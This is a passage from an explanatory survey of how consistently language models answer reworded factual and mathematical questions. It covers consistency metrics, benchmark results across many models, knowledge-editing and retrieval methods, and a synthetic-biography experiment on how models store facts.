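# Consistency of language model answers under paraphrase, and methods for updating what models know

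## What consistency means and how a model's knowledge can be changed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who ask a model the same factual question seldom word it the same way. A model is consistent if its answers to equivalent questions agree. It can be consistent without being correct, since it can give the same wrong answer to every wording. If someone corrects the model, the correction may or may not hold when the next person words the question differently.

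Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed the research and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers mean freedom from logical contradiction, some mean stable moral judgements, and some never define the word. For factual questions, it usually means only that a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning.

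### How a model stores and produces an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Its weights are the millions or billions of numbers set during training, and they store whatever the model retains about the world. Each token's numbers pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred in current models, and each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so that "bank" after "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" after "money". The feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms each token's numbers separately. These blocks hold about two thirds of a model's weights, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a primer for researchers outside the field.

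A token's hidden state is the list of numbers that represents it at a given point in the model's layers. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that attention and the MLP each add their output to the hidden state rather than replacing it. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the starting numbers plus everything the layers have added so far, which lets researchers study what each layer contributed.

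After its last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Deterministic (or "greedy") decoding always takes the most probable token. Random decoding draws a token according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens.

Greedy decoding should remove that variation, but on hosted models it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. A different order gives a slightly different sum, which sometimes changes which of two close tokens the model outputs.

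### Rewording, reframing and asking again

Suppose a patient wants to know whether meditation therapy is safe for anxiety disorders. An experimenter can vary the question in the following ways.

| Variation | First question | Second question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | Is meditation therapy safe for anxiety disorders? | Is it safe to treat anxiety disorders with meditation therapy? |
| Framing | Is meditation therapy safe for anxiety disorders? | Is meditation therapy dangerous for anxiety disorders? |
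| Resampling | Is meditation therapy safe for anxiety disorders? | Is meditation therapy safe for anxiety disorders? (identical, with random decoding) |

A paraphrase is a request for exactly the same information, so any change in the verdict is an inconsistency. Framing changes which answer the question suggests. The safe/dangerous pair follows a template from *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which studies how patients' phrasing affects medical answers. In this pair, "yes" to one question agrees with "no" to the other, so the experimenter has to compare the conclusions rather than the words.

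Yun and colleagues describe their framed pairs as semantically equivalent. That is nearly right, but where the evidence is thin, "no, nobody has shown that it is safe" and "no, nobody has shown that it is dangerous" are both honest answers. A framed question also suggests which answer the asker expects, and a model that tends to agree with its users may give that answer. A plain paraphrase carries no such suggestion, so this tendency doesn't explain why a model would answer it inconsistently.

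Resampling leaves the question unchanged and is mainly used as a control. If a model with random decoding gives different answers to two wordings, either the wording or the randomness may be responsible. Yun and colleagues therefore also draw two answers to the same positively framed question and measure how often the two agree. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead used deterministic decoding when they tested thirteen models on paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

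### The first measurements

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues set the pattern for this work in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, early models that fill in a missing word rather than hold a conversation. Their benchmark, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or who makes a product. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should yield the same television network. The models could choose only from a list of possible answers for each relation, which made the task easier. For the 31 relations with a single right answer, Elazar and colleagues counted how often two wordings of the same fact produced the same answer, whether or not it was true.

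The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both paraphrases in 61.1% of pairs. It gave the right answer 48.1% of the time in a standard wording, but gave it in every wording only 29.5% of the time. Consistency varied greatly by relation, at 92% for capital cities and 44% for ownership.

For comparison, the researchers scored a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject. It is 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

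They also tried to reduce the inconsistency by training the smaller BERT-base further, using only three relations. This training combined ordinary fill-in-the-blank practice with a penalty for predicting different answers to different wordings. On 25 other relations, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. With the penalty alone, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, because the model learned to give the same wrong answers to different wordings.

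*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended the benchmark to 45 other languages and found inconsistency to be a much bigger problem in those languages than in English. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) cleaned up the English version but kept the closed list of answers.

Such lists make scoring simple, but they don't reflect how people use chatbots. Later work moved to free-form answers, where two replies can mean the same thing but share few words. Scoring also had to change, and Novikova and colleagues describe a shift from matching tokens to comparing meanings. Faghih and colleagues combine free-form answers with paraphrases that they checked to make sure the meaning stayed the same, a step that many earlier studies had skipped or done loosely.

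### Four combinations, four remedies

Elazar and colleagues give examples of BERT-large's answers to three wordings of the same fact. The examples cover every combination of consistent or inconsistent and right or wrong.

| Fact asked for | Correct answer | BERT-large's three answers | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of Wales | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | Consistent and right |
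| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | Inconsistent, right in one wording |
| Developer of iCloud | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony | Inconsistent, never right |
| Developer of Yahoo! Messenger | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | Consistent and wrong |

The answer "Cardiff" is already correct, but correcting some other fact may change it, so anyone who updates a model has to retest answers that were already right.

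For Adriaan Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman, one of the three answers was right. The fact is therefore probably already in the weights, and teaching it again wouldn't fix the problem of recalling it, although one correct answer in three from a list of place names could also be luck. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test whether a fact is missing from a model or stored but inaccessible. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing piece. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions, using two phrasings in each of two directions (which band played its first gig at this club, and at which club did this band play its first gig).

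By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer at once. When models could write out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly. Wording does not explain all of the shortfall, since a model had to pass all four questions and reversed questions are hard in themselves. Models would probably lack more facts from rarer material, because developers make sure to train on sources like Wikipedia. Still, when a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, time to reason or a second wording may help more than adding new facts.

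The iCloud answers look like guesses. If the model lacks the fact, somebody has to supply it or get the model to say that it doesn't know. A user who asks twice can take differing answers as a warning, but they are only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on facts it got right in at least one wording and 48.1% on facts it never got right.

The model answers the Yahoo! Messenger question with Microsoft however it is worded, so its answers alone don't reveal the error. Asking again, or taking a majority vote over several wordings, only makes Microsoft look better supported. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines a closely related problem, the self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that a model repeats in every random sample drawn for the same question. Error detectors that rely on agreement between samples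 do about as well as chance on these errors, or worse. Finding such an error requires evidence from outside the model's own answers, and fixing it requires displacing an answer that the model already prefers. The right answer may still be stored in the weights of a model that firmly gives a wrong one, and only a test like the storage test of Calderon and colleagues could show whether it is.

### Routes to a correction

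A model's weights don't change after release unless someone updates them, so its knowledge becomes outdated as drug guidelines, prices and office-holders change. Methods for correcting this knowledge differ in what they alter.

| Route | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in the prompt | What the model reads before this answer | While the text stays in the context window, the stretch of text a model can process at once |
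| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | The prompt again, which a search fills from an outside collection | While the collection holds the document and the search finds it |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples | Many weights, or a small set of added ones | Until later training overwrites it |
| Knowledge editing | A few weights chosen for one fact, or an added memory | Until later edits interfere |
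| Self-updating | The weights, through training data or weight changes that the model produces | Until later updates overwrite it |

A correction typed into the prompt doesn't carry over to the next conversation, where the model relies on its unchanged weights again. Retrieval automatically adds information from documents to the prompt for every question. This is convenient because an editor can revise a document once without changing the model.

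In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) compared several ways of updating what models know, using events from January 2024 to October 2025. They chose older models whose training data ended before 2024. Without any update, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 correctly answered 11.3% of the simplest questions about the new events. Fine-tuning raised this to 71.2% and retrieval to 80.3%. ROME and MEMIT, two editing methods that find where a model recalls a fact and alter the weights there, lowered it to 2.9% and 8.0%.

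However, fine-tuning and retrieval both lowered accuracy on questions about the years before 2024. The original model answered 46.0% of these correctly and the fine-tuned model 35.1%, a case of forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. With retrieval, accuracy fell further, to 10.8%. Forgetting cannot explain that drop, because retrieval does not change the weights. Presumably the passages about 2024 and 2025 drew the model away from older answers it could otherwise give, in which case removing them would restore those answers.

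Methods for updating a model rank differently on whether a correction carries over to a paraphrase and whether it lasts. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) gave five models of 4 to 8 billion weights 283 recent findings on cancer treatments, in weekly batches. GRACE, an editing method that stores corrections in an added memory, raised accuracy by 46 percentage points on the question as taught but by half a point on a paraphrase, probably because only the original wording triggers the memory. Continued training raised accuracy by 49 points on the original question and 36 on the paraphrase. But the trained models lost about 20 to 30 points on earlier findings as later batches came in, while GRACE kept the little it had gained.

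Retrieval by keyword search improved accuracy by only 11 points in this experiment, partly because it placed the right document among its top three results only about 40% of the time. When the researchers put the correct evidence in the prompt, accuracy rose by 20 to 50 points on every type of task. Liu and colleagues got a different result from retrieval, possibly because their collection held short, dated facts rather than abstracts of clinical trials.

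Changing weights can also damage a model's knowledge of facts that nobody meant to edit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such side effects inevitable, but their size varies widely. Thede and colleagues found that MEMIT badly damaged knowledge of neighbouring facts about cancer treatment but lowered the score on a set of general facts from Wikidata, a public database, by only about two points.

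Self-updating also risks introducing new errors, because the model writes its own training examples or works out the changes to its own weights. If it makes a mistake at that stage, the mistake goes into the weights along with the correction.

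## Thirteen models asked the same questions in several wordings

Elazar and colleagues measured consistency in models that fill in a single missing word. Faghih and colleagues measured it in thirteen chat models that write their own answers to factual questions and mathematics problems. Rewording the questions barely affected the models' average scores, but it often changed which questions they got right.

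### The questions, the paraphrases and the marking

The researchers drew random samples from four public benchmarks. SimpleQA (1,129 sampled questions) asks for obscure facts with short answers, and TruthfulQA (511) covers common misconceptions. GSM8K (989) has school-level arithmetic word problems, and MATH-500 (152) has harder mathematics problems. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, two versions of Llama 3, Qwen-2.5, and six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The newest models date from spring 2025.

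GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following a tip such as "reorder the clauses" or a requested tone such as "formal". The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions asked for exactly the same thing. An entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, also had to find that each question implied the other. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these filters 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

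All thirteen models answered with deterministic decoding, so differences between a model's answers to the same question should come almost entirely from the wording. Four of the models also marked each answer to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a mark counted only if at least three of them agreed. For mathematics, the researchers compared final answers, treating equal forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same.

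### Scoring several answers to one question

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| B | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| C | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
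| D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Faghih and colleagues' measures give the following results for this model.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original accuracy | Questions answered correctly in the original wording | 50% (A and B) |
| Average accuracy | Correct answers across all wordings | 50% (10 of 20) |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Questions whose most common mark is "correct" | 50% (A and C) |
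| Mismatch rate | Questions where the original mark differs from the majority mark | 50% (B and C) |
| Non-determinism rate | Questions that receive at least two different marks | 50% (B and C) |
| "Any" accuracy | Questions answered correctly in at least one wording | 75% (A, B and C) |
| "Strict" accuracy | Questions answered correctly in every wording | 25% (A) |

The first three scores are identical, although the model's result depends on the wording for half the questions. The reliability gap is "any" accuracy minus "strict" accuracy, which is 50 points here. "Non-determinism" refers only to differences between wordings, which is an odd use of the term because decoding is deterministic.

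The mismatch and non-determinism rates measure agreement, not correctness, so a model that gets everything wrong in every wording scores a perfect 0% on both. Elazar and colleagues' BERT-base lost accuracy when they trained it for agreement alone, and *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model for questions about medical images answered "Yes" to all of them after similar training and its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%.

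### Stable averages, unstable answers

Across the four benchmarks, average accuracy was usually within 5 points of original accuracy, and never more than 7.3 points away. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, which tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in five paraphrases. Scores fell, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. A single wording is therefore a reasonable basis for comparing models, though results on individual questions can be misleading.

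Six of the thirteen models show how this looks on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Original accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy | Mismatch rate | "Any" accuracy | "Strict" accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2% | 62.4% | 13.7% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 56.3% | 16.4% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 52.7% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 29.8% |
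| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 47.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

The averages stay stable because gains and losses cancel out. For GPT-4.1, the majority vote overturned 5.8% of the answers that were originally right and corrected 13.5% of those that weren't. About three times as many answers were originally right, so these changes affected 4.4% and 3.2% of all questions respectively, a net loss of 1.2 points. Qwen 3 1.7B's accuracy did not change at all, even though 23.1% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

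In their main results, Faghih and colleagues report non-determinism rates of up to just over 47%, the the rate for the smallest Qwen 3 model on GSM8K. These main rates may be too low. The reliability gap can't exceed the non-determinism rate, because any question that counts towards "any" but not "strict" accuracy must have received conflicting marks. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, however, the gap is 27.2 points and the main non-determinism rate is 21.0%. Figures in the paper's appendix imply a rate of about 30%, which is consistent with the gap. The appendix also gives two conflicting sets of "strict" scores for the mathematics benchmarks, so the reliability gaps on the factual benchmarks are safer to use.

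On SimpleQA, much of the mismatch doesn't involve correct answers. Qwen 3 1.7B got only 1.1% of the original questions right but had a mismatch rate of 21.8%. Correct answers were involved in only about one of those 22 percentage points. In the rest, the model gave a wrong answer to the original wording and usually declined to answer the others, or the reverse. This matters to users because wording affects whether the model guesses, but it doesn't show that the model knows the answer. By contrast, nearly two thirds of GPT-4.1's 13.9% mismatch involved a correct answer.

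Comparing marks can also miss disagreement, because two different wrong answers both count as incorrect. Across two randomly chosen wordings of the same MATH-500 problem, Llama 3 8B gave different answers 45% of the time, but its marks differed only 11% of the time.

### Faulty paraphrases and faulty marking

Some of this apparent inconsistency comes from the test. On GSM8K, average accuracy was 3.3 to 6.4 points below original accuracy for all thirteen models, strong or weak. Human annotators disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they checked, so paraphrases that changed the problem may account for a few points of that drop.

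Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase as well. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain a third to a half of the strongest models' small mismatch on arithmetic, but very little of the mismatch in weaker models.

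Comparing models can expose such errors. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models whether reworded mathematical theorems were true. If most models accept a theorem in its standard wording but reject the same paraphrase, the paraphrase is probably at fault. This check caught seven faulty paraphrases among fifteen that changed a connecting phrase. Some had turned a one-way "if" into "if and only if", which made a true theorem false. The check also found four faulty paraphrases in MathCheck, a published benchmark with 129 groups of questions. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, because its answers to those questions had matched the answer key.

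Rewording a prompt can also make a model answer in the wrong format. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, gave five small models tasks that called for a bare label or a single choice. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the models often replied in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the replies to these reworded prompts contained the correct label. Software that looks for an exact match would mark most of the others wrong, even if the model meant the right answer.

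Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that marking errors of this kind account for much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models with twelve prompt templates, which changed the instructions and answer format but not the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when software compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another model marked the replies, the scores had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point.

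Better marking removes the large swings in average scores, but stable averages can again hide changes on individual questions. Human annotators marked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks in all twelve templates. Correctness varied across templates for 27% of the questions overall and for 48% of those from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The wording of a judging prompt can also affect a model judge's decisions, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out in reply to Hua and colleagues. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini chose the better of two responses using two judging prompts with the same meaning. Its usual choice was the same under both prompts for only seven of ten questions. Marking an answer against a known solution is probably easier than choosing between two responses, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge when they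 switched judges. Faghih and colleagues add further protection by requiring three of four judges to agree.

### Latent knowledge or extra tries

GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and 49.2% in at least one wording. Faghih and colleagues interpret the higher figure as latent knowledge, facts that a model has stored but doesn't reliably recall. They argue that a model writing a free-form answer is very unlikely to be right by luck. A question like "What is the capital of France?" has thousands of possible answers, even if only cities are counted.

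However, each extra wording gives the model another try. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly in each of six wordings, independently of the others. It will be right at least once about 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶), and right in all six less than 0.1% of the time. Adding more wordings raises "any" accuracy and lowers "strict" accuracy, even though the model stays the same. A 30% chance also doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that has narrowed a question down to three plausible years could reach it by guessing.

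Real models are far more stable than this example on most questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on SimpleQA was 37.4%. If it had that chance of being right on every question in every wording, it would answer 94% of questions correctly in at least one of six wordings ("any" accuracy) and about 0.3% correctly in all six ("strict" accuracy). The actual figures were 49.2% and 25.0%. The model was therefore never right on about half the questions, and right in some wordings but not others on about a quarter. Only that quarter could involve latent knowledge that some wordings bring out and others don't.

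If rewording a question only gave the model extra random tries, repeating the question in the same words should produce as much variation. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested this with four of the same models and questions from three of the same benchmarks. Each model answered seven wordings of each question, five times per wording, with random decoding. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen 3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. Wording therefore has an effect beyond randomness, but this test would also detect an effect on guesses.

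A fairer test would give wrong answers the same number of chances as right ones. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for multiple-choice questions, called ParaEval. The standard method picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and ParaEval does this using the most probable wording of every option. For a model with 1 billion weights, using the most probable rewording of only the correct option raised accuracy on school science questions by about 8 points, while doing so for only the wrong options lowered it by about 12. "Any" accuracy is like rewording only the correct option, since it gives the right answer several chances to appear and ignores how often a particular wrong answer appears.

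The majority-vote results are another reason for caution. If a model knew a fact and an unlucky wording interfered, most other wordings should produce the right answer, and voting should raise accuracy. On SimpleQA, voting raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by only 0.1 points and lowered GPT-4o's from 19.8% to 16.3%. A right answer that appears in a minority of wordings may still reflect something in the weights, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't pick it out. Calderon and colleagues' storage test measures more directly whether the model has stored the fact.

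### Correcting for compounding accuracy

"Strict" accuracy has the opposite problem. It requires a model to be right every time, so even a model with 96% accuracy will fail on a fair number of questions because it has several chances to make a mistake. In Thomas and Thomas's experiment, DeepSeek V3 was 96.4% accurate and Claude Haiku 4.5 was 86.0% accurate, but their "strict" scores were 82% and 50%, so a 10-point difference became a 32-point one. If errors were independent across six wordings, the same accuracies would produce "strict" scores of about 80% and 40%.

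The researchers shuffled each model's right and wrong marks among all the items to see how much of the difference accuracy alone would produce. This kept each model's accuracy the same but removed any clustering of errors on the same theorem. The shuffled marks produced a 40-point spread between the best and worst models, wider than the real spread. The real "strict" scores were about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones on average, because a model that failed one wording of a theorem was more likely to fail another.

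Thomas and Thomas therefore propose a conditional inconsistency rate, which is the share of theorems a model judges correctly in the standard wording but gets wrong in at least one checked paraphrase. For the fairest comparison, they used the 43 theorems that all the models got right in the standard wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one paraphrase wrong for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. On a larger set, with 84 such theorems, the rates were 9.5% and 41.7%.

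This correction compares all models on the same theorems, but it doesn't fully remove compounding. With about six paraphrases per theorem, a failure rate of only 9% per paraphrase produces a conditional rate of 42% if errors are independent. More accurate models still tended to have lower rates. Faghih and colleagues' flip rate, the share of originally right answers that the majority vote overturns, is less affected because a single wrong answer doesn't change the majority. On SimpleQA, the flip rate was 11.3% for GPT-4.1 and 31.9% for GPT-4o.

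Claude Haiku 4.5's failures were mostly repeatable. Thomas and Thomas drew eight random samples for each wording and called a failure systematic if at most two of the eight were right. The model systematically failed a paraphrase of 35.4% of the theorems it knew, compared with 37.5% when they also counted less regular failures. Rewording made Haiku doubt true statements more often than it made it accept false ones. In a test that paired each theorem with a subtly false version, it accepted 50% of the true theorems and rejected 82% of the false ones in every wording.

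Different models also had trouble with different types of rewording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of paraphrases that reversed a comparison, such as "0 ≤ √x" for "√x ≥ 0", while GPT-4o failed none. GPT-4o did worse when a paraphrase replaced a term with its definition, such as "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime". Each type had few items, but a benchmark's choice of paraphrases can evidently affect which model looks more consistent.

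### Asking the model to paraphrase first

Faghih and colleagues also tested a remedy called self-paraphrasing, in which a model writes several paraphrases of the user's question and then answers with all of them in view. The prompt also instructs the model to say when it doesn't know the answer. The researchers tried this with seven models on part of SimpleQA and report an improvement for six, because the share of correct answers rose. Wrong answers also rose, in most cases by much more.

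| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Share of attempted answers that were correct, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
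| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

Most of these models changed mainly by attempting more questions. GPT-3.5 had declined to answer about half of them and now declined fewer than a fifth. Its answers rose by a net 32 percentage points, of which only 3 were correct and the rest wrong. GPT-4o, the one model that Faghih and colleagues don't count as improved, answered less often and was right more often when it did.

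Self-paraphrasing looks best on GPT-4.1, where correct answers rise by 2.4 points and wrong answers barely increase. This could reflect better recall, but the gain is small and comes from one benchmark. A fair assessment would have to set a penalty for wrong answers or compare the methods when they attempt the same share of questions.

### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

The six Qwen 3 models allow a cleaner comparison of size because they belong to one family. Each can also answer directly or write out a long chain of reasoning first. Averaged over the four benchmarks, mismatch rates were lower for larger models and when models reasoned first, but there is an exception in the results for individual benchmarks. Each cell below gives the mismatch rate without reasoning, then with it.

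| Qwen 3 size (weights) | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% → 28.4% | 21.9% → 20.0% | 17.7% → 12.5% | 23.3% → 11.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% → 13.7% | 23.1% → 17.7% | 11.4% → 7.2% | 11.9% → 1.6% |
| 4 billion | 20.3% → 18.8% | 19.0% → 10.9% | 5.7% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 3.0% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% → 20.2% | 15.7% → 8.0% | 4.8% → 2.8% | 8.4% → 2.2% |
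| 14 billion | 16.3% → 19.2% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.6% → 2.9% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% → 20.5% | 13.7% → 9.5% | 4.1% → 3.1% | 6.2% → 2.1% |

Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every size on TruthfulQA and both mathematics benchmarks, but raised it at four of six sizes on SimpleQA. Reasoning can help a model work out a sum from the numbers in the question, but it can't supply an obscure fact that the model never stored. None of the Qwen 3 models got more than 5% of SimpleQA right, and reasoning had little effect on their accuracy, but it changed how often some of them guessed. The smallest model looked consistent when it answered directly because it declined 90% of the original questions, compared with 38% when it reasoned.

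The results with and without reasoning don't cover exactly the same questions. On TruthfulQA, for example, the results for the 1.7-billion-weight model cover 385 questions without reasoning and 226 with it, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from the difference in questions.

Larger models are also more stable when the wording doesn't change. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times with random decoding. At a low temperature, three models of about 8 billion weights gave the same answer at least nine times for 53% to 79% of general-knowledge questions. Three models of 50 to 80 billion weights did so for 96% to 99%. Larger models' greater consistency under rewording may therefore partly reflect a stronger preference for one answer, which can be wrong.

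### Results on newer models

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini in April 2026. They wrote 350 easy logic questions, such as whether the ground is wet if it is raining and rain makes the ground wet. Each question had four reformulations, some of which added negations or reversed the correct answer. Both models got 98.9% of the original questions right without extra reasoning. GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for 86.6% of the questions, and GPT-5.4-mini did so for 60.3%.

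Plain rewording caused little of this loss. With surface changes, such as switching from active to passive voice, both models got the original and the reworded question right 98.7% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rate fell to 84.6% with double negation ("Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?") and to 72.4% with the contrapositive, which turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The last two changes add logical steps, so they test more than tolerance for different wording.

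More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on all five versions from 60.3% to 85.4%, but left GPT-5.4's at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on questions with nested negations, but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", because it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times when the answer did follow. As with SimpleQA, reasoning changed how often the model committed to an answer.

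*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) includes a smaller test with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models. Each gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios, with or without reasoning. Ten pairs are too few to show differences between the models or to measure the effect of reasoning.

These results suggest that newer models handle plain rewording well when a question is easy for them. The older models that Faghih and colleagues tested were also fairly stable on problems they could nearly always solve. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was 3.1% on GSM8K, compared with 13.9% on SimpleQA. Neither of the newer tests used obscure facts, so they don't show whether the 2026 models have become more consistent on the questions where wording mattered most.

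## Why wording changes the answer

When a model answers one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, the cause may lie in how it learned the fact or in how it processes the question. Outsiders can rarely tell which with a commercial model, because they don't know what text about the fact was in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the training text. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, instead took an already trained medical model and looked for what changes inside it when a question is reworded.

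### Facts memorised in a single wording

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They turned these facts into a six-sentence biography, using about 50 templates for each sentence. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born in Princeton, New Jersey, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta. In the simplest version of the data, each person had one biography, and the facts always came in the same order.

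The researchers trained a small model (124 million weights) from scratch on the biographies alone, going through them 540 times. It learned them almost by heart, correctly predicting the start of the next fact from the preceding text more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", to teach it the question format. For the test, they asked the same questions about the other half, who had appeared in the biographies but not in the fine-tuning questions.

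The model answered only 9.7% of these questions correctly. It got 33% of birth dates right, probably because the date came straight after the name in every biography, and did much worse on the other facts. A model with 682 million weights, trained for 1,350 passes over the data, also failed. Both models could answer questions about the people in the fine-tuning set, so they had learned the format.

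Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies and repeated the experiment.

| Biographies for each person | Accuracy on people with no training questions |
| --- | --- |
| One, with facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five in different words, with facts in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five in different words, with facts in random orders | 96.6% |

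Repetition alone can't explain the improvement, because the model had already read each biography hundreds of times. Changing the order helped more than changing the words, and doing both nearly solved the problem.

Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also worked. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. However, questions made up 80% of that training mix, far more than in ordinary training data.

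This experiment tests whether a model can answer a question about a fact it has seen as a statement. Each fact had only one question wording, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model gives the same answer to differently worded questions. It does show that a model can recite a fact perfectly and still be unable to use it when the surrounding words change.

### Where the model had put the fact

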